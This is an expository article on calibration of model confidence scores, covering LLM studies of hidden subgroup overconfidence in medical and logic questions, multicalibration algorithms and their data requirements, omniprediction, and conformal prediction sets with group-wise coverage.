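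A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another. GPT-o3 solved 97% of the logic puzzles and was underconfident about them, while GPT-4o solved 36% and was 50 points overconfident. Calibration is therefore difficult to compare between models, because a more accurate model faces fewer questions that are hard for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of models by calibration can change after controlling for accuracy.

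All the models in the LifeEval study date from mid-2025 or earlier. The reasoning models improved on the older chat models, which suggests that newer models' confidence may match question difficulty more closely. But GPT-o3, a reasoning model, was very underconfident on easy question sets, so reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### Subject categories

Woo, Wang and colleagues argue in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) that developers should check calibration separately in each subject. In their test, a model writes two solutions to a problem, picks the better one and gives its confidence in that choice. Three other language models vote on which solution is better, and the choice counts as right if it matches the majority. The problems come from four datasets, which cover mathematics, common misconceptions and common sense. The researchers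 divided each dataset into 8 or 10 categories.

Across 13 models and 17,420 choices, mean confidence was only 0.005 higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, the model was more confident when it was wrong. Disagreement among the three judges doesn't explain this. The difference was still only 0.008 for problems where they all agreed, and 38% of the choices with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong.

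Those numbers don't show that confidence is equally useless for judging single answers. A model's two solutions may both be right or both wrong. There is then little difference in correctness for its confidence to reflect, and the panel's vote may depend on style. The 7-to-8-billion-parameter models in the main comparison matched the panel on only 50 to 62% of problems, where chance would give about 50%.

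Woo and colleagues then scored each model by category. A category counted in a model's favour if the model matched the panel often enough and its mean confidence was close to its rate of matches. They counted these categories under many combinations of thresholds and combined the counts into one number. The strict version of this score used only combinations in which the required match rate exceeded 50% by more than the permitted calibration error. It gave a different ranking from the ECE:

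| Model | ECE (lower is better) | Strict category score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| JiuZhang3.0-7B | 0.199 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.260 | 0.209 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.272 | 0.123 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.385 | 0.000 |

JiuZhang3.0-7B has the best ECE but does far worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the category score because it is overconfident when it is nearly certain. About 54% of its confidences were close to 0.50, and it matched the panel on 49% of those choices. Another 44% were close to 0.985, but it matched the panel on only 58% of those. An engineer who let the model act alone whenever it was nearly certain would get a wrong choice about four times in ten.

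The figures Woo and colleagues give suggest that averaging dilutes the model's overconfidence. They say that the errors at the two confidence levels cancel, but the model would have to be underconfident at one level for that to happen, and it isn't. Its choices at 0.50 are almost perfectly calibrated, and averaging them with the others roughly halves a gap of 0.40. Separating the choices by confidence is enough to reveal the overconfidence, without sorting them by subject.

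The reversal also depends partly on accuracy. In the comparison of small models, JiuZhang3.0-7B matched the panel on only 52% of problems, so it would do badly on a score that requires more than 50% even if its confidence were perfectly calibrated.

There is another reason to doubt that the results are mainly about subjects. Woo and colleagues replaced their categories with seven other divisions, some random, and a broader version of the category score ranked the models similarly each time (rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.92). They treat this as evidence that the method is robust, but random groups can't show that a model is worse at geometry than at algebra. A ranking that stays similar under random grouping therefore probably reflects the models' overall behaviour.

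None of these models had good average calibration, since an ECE of 0.199 is already poor. The reported figure may not be the usual binned ECE, because for two models it is identical to the average gap per category. Eleven of the 13 models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only commercial one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024. The study is good evidence that ranking models by calibration error can mislead buyers, but weak evidence about hidden errors in well-calibrated models.

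### Medical questions with no right option

GPT-5 shows more clearly how a good average can hide a bad group. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then removed the right option from each question and put "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. Choosing this option counted as right. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least about 0.8, as a share of all questions:

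| Model | ECE, original questions | Confident errors, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Confident errors after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.040 | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.193 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.489 | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 had a mean confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 83%. After the removal, its mean confidence fell to 69% and its accuracy fell to 19%. Confident errors rose from 17 to 93.

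Suppose a hospital uses GPT-5 on similar questions, and one in twenty has no right option. If the model behaves as it did in the test, its overall mean confidence will be 80.3% and its accuracy 79.6%, so its calibration will look excellent. But on the questions with no right option, it will be overconfident by 50 points. Anyone who had the right answer could recognise these questions by checking it against the options, but the doctor using the model doesn't have it.

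The test is somewhat unfair to the models. A question may contain enough information to identify a diagnosis that isn't on the list, so "insufficient information" isn't quite the right description. Exams also reward choosing the closest option. GPT-5's confidence did fall, but not nearly far enough. It made far fewer confident errors than GPT-4o, even though it chose the safe option half as often.

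*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions and found that accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain increased their caution far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. GPT-5's confidence hardly changed, falling from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning. They count this as a failure to recognise uncertainty. But the questions still contained the same information, and GPT-5's accuracy didn't fall. A calibrated model's confidence wouldn't have fallen much either, so this part of the study isn't evidence of overconfidence.

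### Descriptions of the patient

A detail that shouldn't affect the answer can still change how often a model is right. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 questions from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. The right answer stayed the same, so they could compare each model's results with and without the sentence.

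They asked each question ten times and calculated confidence from how widely the answers spread over the four options. Ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, and an even spread gives 0. These are the results for four of the nine models after adding that the patient identifies as homosexual:

| Model | Original accuracy | Original confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in Brier score |
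|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | 92.7% | −1.35 points | −1.27 points | +6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | 91.5% | −3.05 points | −0.13 points | +11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | 85.9% | −2.92 points | −2.56 points | +29% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | 74.9% | −7.21 points | −5.49 points | +32% |

Part of the effect comes from adding any sentence of this kind. Saying that the patient identifies as heterosexual lowered the accuracy of the same four models by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Saying "homosexual" instead lowered it more for all four models, and adding a religion as well sometimes lowered it further.

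The Brier score rises when a model makes more mistakes as well as when its calibration worsens, so the higher scores alone don't establish the loss of calibration that Testoni and Calixto infer from them. For two of these models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, because confidence fell by almost as much as accuracy. The gap went from 1.6 to 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B and stayed at about 3.5 for GPT-5.1. GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest failure because it became less accurate without becoming less confident, but it was already overconfident by 13 points.

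The format of the questions made a much bigger difference to GPT-5.1. Testoni and Calixto rewrote the questions to remove the answer options and used another model to judge the answers. An intensive care doctor agreed with that model's judgements 89% of the time. On the rewritten questions without any added description, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 69% and its confidence was 90%. Confidence is calculated slightly differently for free text, but this 21-point gap is six times the gap on multiple-choice questions. A hospital that tested GPT-5.1 with multiple-choice questions and then let doctors type in their own would get a very misleading impression of its reliability.

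In one of these free-text cases, a patient's cirrhosis had caused kidney failure. GPT-5.1 gave the right explanation at first. After Testoni and Calixto added that the patient identified as homosexual, the model attributed the kidney failure to damage from HIV, which nothing in the case supported. Its confidence stayed high, so a rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would have missed the mistake.

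## Does calibrating within subgroups solve the problem?

If a model is overconfident about scans from old machines, an engineer can recalibrate its scores on those scans separately. This stops working when groups overlap. A scan might come from an old machine, a small clinic and an elderly patient, and three separate corrections would give it three different scores. Multicalibration requires a single set of scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap.

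*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to prevent a kind of discrimination that calibration allows. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that number matches the community's average repayment rate, the scores are calibrated within the community, but the bank turns away members who would almost certainly repay. The scores have a large grouping loss within the community. Requiring calibration among those members too would rule out such scores, provided the bank's data can identify them.

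### The definition and its tolerance

A model is multicalibrated if, among the cases in each group that receive a given score, the share that turn out positive equals that score. Multiaccuracy is weaker and only requires each group's mean score to equal its mean outcome. Comparing mean confidence with accuracy subject by subject, as Michael and colleagues did for reading questions and logic puzzles, is a test of multiaccuracy. A model can pass it by giving scores of 1 and 0 at random to a group of cases that all have a true probability of 0.5.

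Nobody can make every gap exactly zero with a limited amount of data, so the working definition includes a tolerance, α. Let P(g) be the share of all cases that belong to group g, and K(g) the average squared gap over the cases in the group. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call a model approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

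K(g) < α / P(g).

The permitted error therefore grows as the group gets rarer. With α = 0.001, the limits are as follows:

| Group's share of cases | Limit on K(g) | Typical gap at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 1 | no real limit |

The original definition treats rare groups differently. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set a minimum group size and give no guarantee for groups below it. They apply the same tolerance to all larger groups, though a small fraction of each group's members may be exempt.

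### Patching the scores

An algorithm can turn any existing scores into multicalibrated ones, using cases with known outcomes:

1. Round the scores to a grid, so that many cases share each value.
2. For every combination of a group and a score, compute the gap between the score and the observed mean outcome.
3. Find the combination for which the share of all cases multiplied by the squared gap is largest. Replace the score of those cases with their observed mean.
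4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, rounding again each time, until every group is within the tolerance.

The engineer saves the patches as a list. To score a new case, a program starts from the model's original score and applies the patches in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes.

It isn't obvious that this ever ends, because a patch for one group can spoil the calibration of another group that shares some of its members. The Brier score shows why it does. Suppose a patch changes the score from v to u for a share w of all cases, where u is their observed mean outcome. Before the patch, the average squared error on these cases is (v − u)² plus the average of (u − Y)², since Y averages to u and the cross term vanishes. After the patch, only the average of (u − Y)² remains. The Brier score over all cases therefore falls by

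w(v − u)².

The Brier score can't go below zero, so the algorithm can make only a limited number of patches of any given size. If a group is outside the tolerance, its values of w(v − u)² add up to at least α over all the scores on the grid. The grid has about 1/α scores, so at least one patch would lower the Brier score by about α² or more. The Brier score starts at 1 or less, so the algorithm can make at most about 1/α² such patches. Rounding adds some error, and Detommaso and colleagues' exact theorem allows fewer than 4/α² rounds, or fewer than 40,000 for α = 0.01.

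The same calculation shows that patching improves the Brier score, apart from a small loss from rounding. As long as the patches come from enough data, multicalibration doesn't force a model to make worse predictions, whereas some other fairness rules, such as requiring equal error rates across groups, can.

Now apply this to the 800/200 example, in which every answer starts with a score of 0.9. Let the groups be the unusual cases and the whole population, and ignore rounding:

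| Step | Score, ordinary cases | Score, unusual cases | Fall in Brier score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | | 0.09 |
| Patch the unusual cases | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.2 × 0.36² = 0.02592 | 0.06408 |
| Patch the population at 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.8 × 0.09² = 0.00648 | 0.0576 |

The two patches together remove 0.0324, the entire grouping loss, while ordinary recalibration would remove none of it. Nobody had to define the ordinary cases as a group, because once the unusual cases have moved to 0.54, only ordinary cases still score 0.9, and calibrating over the whole population is enough to correct them.

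The tolerance α determines how many patches the algorithm makes. With α = 0.01, it stops after the first patch, because the value of the second is below the tolerance. With α = 0.03, it makes no patches, and the model counts as multicalibrated even though it is overconfident by 0.36 on a fifth of its cases.

### Finding groups for a language model

A bank's records have columns for age, income and address, which provide ready-made groups. Questions to a language model usually come without such labels.

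Detommaso and colleagues grouped prompts in two ways. They clustered the prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and they had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. They also found that the standard algorithm overfits, because very few cases may share both a group and an exact score. Their variants correct all of a group's cases at or below a given score, or all those at or above it, so each correction uses more data.

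Grouping by topic can still leave large errors hidden. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started with a predictor that estimated the probability that each answer was right, and multicalibrated it by topic. Among new answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks fine. They then separated these answers by whether the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning:

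| Computer-security answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible answers considered | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All others | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Together | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The better group had 53 answers, and the overall accuracy implies that the worse group had about 34. About 17 of those 34 were right, compared with the nearly 26 implied by their scores. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the comparison had been chosen beforehand, but this one was picked as an illustration from many topics, score ranges and reasoning features.

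The results over whole test sets are better evidence. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or independently checked a step. They used the answers as groups and measured the Brier score on new questions:

| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
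|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all answers together) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning features | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning features to topics reduced the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0%. Calibration within topics was about as good without the reasoning features, so most of the gain probably came from a lower grouping loss. On three of the four test sets, the reasoning features alone did better than the topics alone. They also improved calibration within topics, even though the algorithm never saw the topic labels. One reason may be that the same warning sign predicts errors across subjects. In six topics that Fedorova and colleagues examined, they looked at answers with an initial confidence above 90%. Those whose reasoning expressed uncertainty were less accurate than their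 calibrated scores implied, and the rest were more accurate.

The reasoning only needs to contain features that predict errors and continue to predict them later. It doesn't have to be a faithful record of what the model computed. Each predictor worked best on the test set it was calibrated for, so a hospital would still need labelled answers to the kinds of questions it asks.

Adding groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues proved that new groups can improve the final Brier score only if they provide a more valuable patch at some step, or are still miscalibrated after the algorithm has finished with the old groups. Even then, the final result can be worse, because the algorithm always takes the most valuable patch available.

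### How much data does it take?

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the amount of data needed grows with the accuracy required. Let ε be the largest error allowed in any group, where a group's error is its ECE multiplied by its share of all cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² for plain calibration and 1/ε³ for multicalibration. Reducing ε tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many cases for plain calibration and about 1,000 times as many for multicalibration.

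Plain calibration needs so little data because a constant score can satisfy it, and that means estimating only one average.

The larger data requirement applies if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, even as slowly as a power of log(1/ε). With a fixed number of groups, the requirement stays proportional to 1/ε², because an engineer can divide the population into cells according to which groups each case belongs to, then estimate the average outcome in each cell. But k groups can produce up to 2ᵏ cells, and the data needed grows in proportion to the number of cells, which can reach 1,024 with 10 groups and more than a million with 20.

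The best algorithms avoid that multiplication. The amount of data they need grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so they can handle a very large number of groups. If a hospital records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, there are 77,520 overlapping groups defined by the answers to four of them, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 11.

Early algorithms needed far more data. The number of cases the original one needs is proportional to 1/ε⁷ when converted to the same measure. The first algorithms to reach 1/ε³ produced randomised scores, so the same patient could get a different score each time. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, credits Noarov and Roth with removing the randomness the same year.

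Computing time is a separate obstacle. Checking every group one by one becomes impractical if the collection contains, say, every group that a small decision tree can define. An algorithm can instead use a learning program to search for a miscalibrated group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibration is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. That is hard in general, but ordinary learning programs often do it well in practice. Okoroafor showed that an algorithm with a perfect learning program of this kind needs about d/ε³ cases, where d measures how complex the collection of groups is.

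Okoroafor also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, measuring a given model's multicalibration error is computationally harder for some collections of groups than training a multicalibrated model from scratch. A regulator might therefore be unable to verify a developer's claim of multicalibration, even with plenty of data.

### Who chooses the groups?

Multicalibration protects only the groups in the collection. If nobody thinks to include scans from old machines as a group, or the records don't show which machine made each scan, the model can remain just as overconfident on those scans.

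Using a large collection of groups partly solves this problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues intended the collection to include every group that a simple rule could pick out from the data, whether or not anyone considers it important. It might then cover old scans through some combination of image features that nobody has named. The automatic searches described earlier can also suggest groups, and the reasoning features show that a group can be useful even if people don't care about it for its own sake.

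But the collection can't include every possible group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the cases a model gets wrong also form a group, and only a perfect model would be calibrated on that group. As with the tests discussed earlier, a fair collection contains only groups that someone could recognise before the outcome.

### Rare groups get the weakest guarantee

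In the earlier example with 2 unusual answers in every 1,000, patching them would lower the Brier score by just 0.0004, even though the model is overconfident by 0.45 on them. With a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm never makes the patch. This is a serious weakness if the rare cases are also the dangerous ones, since the definition gives no extra weight to harmful mistakes.

A smaller tolerance would force the patch, but the engineer then needs enough data to trust it. Hansen and colleagues explain that the known bounds on the required sample size grow in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the data. They left groups below 0.5% of the data out of their experiments because patches based on a handful of cases fit noise.

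A hospital that directly collects labelled cases of a rare condition, as suggested earlier for testing, can also set a fixed limit on the error for that group. The work required then depends on how hard the cases are to find, rather than on how little the group contributes to an average. Someone has to name the group first, so for rare groups, a large, automatically generated collection of subgroups is a poor substitute for knowing which conditions to worry about.

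### Does ordinary training do just as well?

Hansen and colleagues compared patching with simpler methods on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, mostly by attributes such as race, age and education, and measured smooth ECE in the worst group. On the tabular datasets alone, they ran patching algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models.

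Models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within these groups. For simple neural networks on tabular data, patching made no statistically significant improvement on most datasets. The exception was a set of US mortgage applications, where it reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 for several kinds of model. Patching also helped models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much.

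Four of their results show how much the benefit varies. The patching column is for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, with its best settings:

| Model and data | No correction | Patching | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
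| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On text and images, patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, sometimes by half or more. The biggest reduction was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a network that detects cancer in tissue images.

Isotonic regression worked here even though it can't separate cases with the same score, because the error within a group includes ordinary calibration loss as well as the effects of grouping. If a model is overconfident by a similar amount in every group, a single curve corrects them all. The results on tables therefore suggest that the chosen attributes revealed little further error once overall calibration was good, though other groups might have revealed more. Fedorova and colleagues found large improvements after ordinary recalibration because their reasoning features separated answers that were likely to be wrong from similarly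 scored answers that were likely to be right.

Some of the remaining worst-group errors may also be noise. The medical survey had about 10,000 people, so a group just above the 0.5% minimum would contain little more than 50, and only some of those were in the test set. Small samples usually bias the measured error upward, and picking the worst of many small groups adds to that bias.

Patching uses labelled cases that could have gone into training a better model. The proof that patching improves the Brier score doesn't account for this, because it compares the same model before and after. On the mortgage data, the neural network's worst-group error was lowest with 40% of the training data set aside for patching, but its accuracy was about 2% lower than with 10% set aside, where accuracy was highest. Reusing the training data for patches sometimes worked, but on a dataset of credit defaults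 it raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. A model that fits its training data closely looks calibrated on that data, so the algorithm finds few real errors to correct.

There is also a theoretical reason why ordinary training might be enough. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) considers groups that a small neural network with k nodes can recognise. If a large network is miscalibrated on such a group, attaching the small network to it and adding a correction gives a slightly larger network with a lower squared error. The error can't keep falling noticeably as networks grow, so at most sizes the best possible network already includes the correction. For a tolerance α, the number of exceptional sizes is at most (k + 2)/α, which is 10,200 for k = 100 and α = 0.01.

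This result applies to the best network of a given size, and nobody has shown that ordinary training finds that network. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading it as "fairness comes for free". The result's guarantee is also weak for rare groups. With α = 0.01, it limits a group's calibration gap multiplied by the group's share of cases to about 0.1, which by itself allows a gap of any size in a group that makes up 5% of cases.

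In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) change the algorithm in response to the findings of Hansen and colleagues. They suspect that much of the trouble comes from rounding the scores after every patch, because a badly chosen grid leaves too few cases at some scores and the errors build up. The method they analyse trains a new model in each round, with the previous round's score as an extra input, and rounds the scores only once, at the end. They prove that this gives multicalibration if the models in each round are flexible enough. The method doesn't necessarily need less data, but an engineer can adjust the grid afterwards without retraining.

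Hansen and colleagues give developers sensible practical advice. Isotonic regression takes little compute and has no settings to tune, so it makes sense to try it first and then measure the calibration error in each group that matters. If a group is still badly calibrated and has enough labelled cases, patching is worth the extra data it needs.

### One score for people with different costs

A model's developer often doesn't know what a mistake will cost the people who use it. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit, acting on a wrong answer loses c units, and not acting changes nothing. It is then best to act if the probability of being right is above c/(1 + c). Here is what three users with different costs would gain from the 1,000 answers, using the original score or the patched ones:

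| Cost of an error (c) | Act above | Gain with 0.9 for all | Gain with 0.99 and 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 500 | 760 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | 640 |

The user with c = 4 acts on all 1,000 answers under the original score and gains 900 − 4 × 100 = 500. With the patched scores, this user acts only on the 800 ordinary answers and gains 792 − 4 × 8 = 760. The user with c = 19 can't act on any answers until the scores separate the two kinds. The same patched scores are best for all three users, and the developer didn't need to know any user's value of c.

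*Omnipredictors* (2021) proves a general version of this for a score that is multicalibrated for a class of models (the definition extends from groups to models that output numbers). Each user converts the score into an action with a simple formula for their own loss function, which measures how bad each action is given the outcome. On average, the resulting actions are nearly as good as those of the best model in the class, even one trained specifically for that loss function. The theorem covers loss functions that are convex and change gradually with the action. It applies to a yes-or-no choice if the action is the probability of choosing yes, because the expected loss is then linear in that probability.

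The proof starts with the cases at one score level and any competing model from the class. Multicalibration means that, among these cases, the competitor's output gives almost no further information about the outcome. Since the loss is also convex, replacing the competitor's varying outputs with their average can't noticeably increase the expected loss. That average is a single action for the whole level, and the user's formula already picks the best single action.

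Plain calibration provides part of this. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) shows that users of a calibrated score can correctly predict their own average losses. In the example, the user with c = 4 correctly expects to gain 500 from the original scores. Multicalibration also guarantees that no rule in the class would have gained much more. This isn't true of the original scores, since a rule of acting only on ordinary cases gains 760.

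The original theorem assumes that losses depend only on the action and the outcome. In medicine they often depend on the patient too, since the same missed diagnosis can be far more dangerous for one person than for another. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* extends omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual. The guarantee still covers only the average loss over the population, so a clinic that mainly treats patients from a rare group could do much worse than the theorem suggests.

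Omniprediction also needs less data than multicalibration. Okoroafor cites algorithms that achieve it with a number of cases proportional to 1/ε² times a factor for the complexity of the costs and models involved. A developer who only wants to support good average decisions can therefore use omniprediction instead of multicalibration. But good average decisions don't require accurate scores within every group, so omniprediction doesn't guarantee that a patient's score of 0.95 is reliable for people with the same condition.

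## What does a prediction set guarantee about a particular case?

A doctor who can't rely on the probability of a single diagnosis may still find it useful to have a short list that almost always contains the right one. Such a list is called a prediction set, and coverage is how often these sets contain the right answer. Conformal prediction can build them from any model, even one with badly calibrated scores, and reach a chosen coverage with limited data. But this coverage, like calibration, is an average over cases.

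### Building a set from held-out cases

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses n cases with known answers that played no part in training the model. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the steps are as follows:

1. For each held-out case, compute how badly the model fits the right answer. One choice is one minus the probability the model gave that answer. Statisticians call this number a conformal score, but "misfit" avoids confusion with the confidence score.
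2. Sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the cut-off. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new case, compute the misfit of every possible answer, and include each answer whose misfit is no larger than the cut-off.

For the program that reads skin photographs, with 999 held-out photographs and a target of 90%, the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the 900th smallest misfit is 0.92. For the photograph described earlier, the program gave 0.85 to a harmless mole, 0.10 to a rash and 0.05 to melanoma, so the misfits are 0.15, 0.90 and 0.95. The prediction set contains the mole and the rash, whose misfits are below 0.92, but leaves out melanoma.

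The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. Suppose the 999 held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Then the misfit of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that coverage is at least 1 − α for any model and any definition of misfit. If ties have zero probability, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

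The guarantee assumes that cases are exchangeable, as independent cases from one population are. It generally stops applying when a hospital replaces its machines, because scans from before and after the change are no longer exchangeable.

The 90% is also an average over the held-out samples the hospital might have drawn. For independent cases without ties, the coverage from one sample typically differs from 90% by about 1 percentage point with 999 held-out cases and 3 points with 99. With fewer than nine cases, the position in step 2 is larger than n, so there is no cut-off and the set must include every possible answer. A 99% target needs at least 99 cases to have a cut-off.

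A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger.

### The averaging problem returns

A hospital can meet a 90% target by covering nine tenths of its patients 95% of the time and the remaining tenth only 45% of the time:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.

The hospital's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis in 90% of cases overall, but for one patient in ten, the set is more likely to miss the right diagnosis than to contain it. The 90% figure is marginal coverage, which is averaged over all cases. Conditional coverage, which is the coverage for a particular kind of patient, can be far lower.

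Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who tells patients the range by which a drug should lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%.

The size of a prediction set may not show that the model is less reliable on a particular case. In the earlier example, 1,000 answers have a score of 0.9, of which 800 are ordinary cases (right with probability 0.99) and 200 are unusual (0.54). If each question has two possible answers, the model gives 0.9 to its own answer and 0.1 to the other, so the misfit is 0.1 when the model is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. With these as the held-out cases and a target of 85%, the cut-off is the 851st smallest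 misfit, which is 0.1. Every set then contains only the model's own answer. The sets for unusual cases look as certain as the others, although they miss the right answer 46% of the time.

Raising the target to 95% moves the cut-off to 0.9, so every set contains both answers and tells the doctor nothing. A separate cut-off for each kind of case does much better:

| Cut-offs | Answers per set, ordinary | Coverage, ordinary | Answers per set, unusual | Coverage, unusual |
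|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all, 85% target | 1 | 99% | 1 | 54% |
| One for all, 95% target | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Separate, 95% target | 1 | 99% | 2 | 100% |

A set with both answers doesn't help with an unusual case, but it does show the doctor that the model can't settle the question.

### Separate cut-offs and their cost

An engineer can get separate cut-offs by sorting the held-out cases into groups and running the same procedure in each. This method, called Mondrian conformal prediction, guarantees the target coverage within every group. The groups can't overlap, and the engineer has to define them without looking at the held-out answers.

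Each group also needs enough cases of its own. Nine are enough to set a cut-off for 90% coverage, but that cut-off is the largest of the nine misfit scores, and there is a 13% chance that the group's actual coverage is below 80%. The guarantee still holds on average over possible samples, but a hospital has only one sample, and its coverage could be well below 90%.

The groups can also be the possible answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version in which at least 90% of the patients with a given disease get a set that includes it. A new patient's disease is unknown, so the program tests each candidate disease against the held-out cases that had it. In the skin example, if the program often gave real melanomas a low probability, the cut-off for melanoma might be 0.97. Melanoma's misfit of 0.95 is below that, so it goes into the set. At the 90% level, a disease with fewer than nine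 held-out cases goes into every set. This is a safe default for a rare and dangerous disease, but sets become long if many diseases are rare.

Suppose the hospital wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of its patients, but nobody knows which groups to worry about. It could aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in a single group with a tenth of the patients, that group's miss rate would be 0.5% / 10% = 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage can be extremely wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method that provides this guarantee for every population can produce substantially narrower intervals on average. It is more practical to protect a limited collection of groups, such as groups of similar patients.

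### Overlapping groups and changing populations

Separate cut-offs for each group conflict when a case belongs to more than one group, just as separate recalibrations do. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) solves this by giving each case a cut-off equal to a base amount plus an adjustment for every group the case belongs to.

The program chooses the adjustments by minimising a loss. With a 90% target, the loss grows by 0.9 for each unit by which a misfit exceeds its cut-off and by 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. If a group's adjustment is raised slightly, the loss falls by 0.9 per unit for each member above the cut-off and rises by 0.1 per unit for each member below it. These changes balance when one member in ten is above the cut-off. Because each group has its own adjustment, the balance holds in every group at once. The program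 also includes the new case in the fit, trying each candidate answer in turn, so that it treats the new case the same way as the held-out ones.

For independent cases from one population, coverage in every group is at least the target. If the misfits vary continuously, it exceeds the target by at most

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of cases).

With 20 groups and 5,000 held-out cases, this excess is at most 4 percentage points for a group with a tenth of the cases and 40 points for a group with a hundredth. A limit of 40 points doesn't rule out sets that contain every possible answer. A randomised version of the method reaches the target exactly.

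The same method can protect against changes in the population. In the earlier example, a hospital takes over a clinic where old machines are common. If the fit has an adjustment for old machines, coverage stays at or above the target for any mix of old and new machines, as long as the scans from each type, and their relation to the diagnosis, are the same as before. More generally, the guarantee holds for every reweighting of the population in a family that the engineer chooses.

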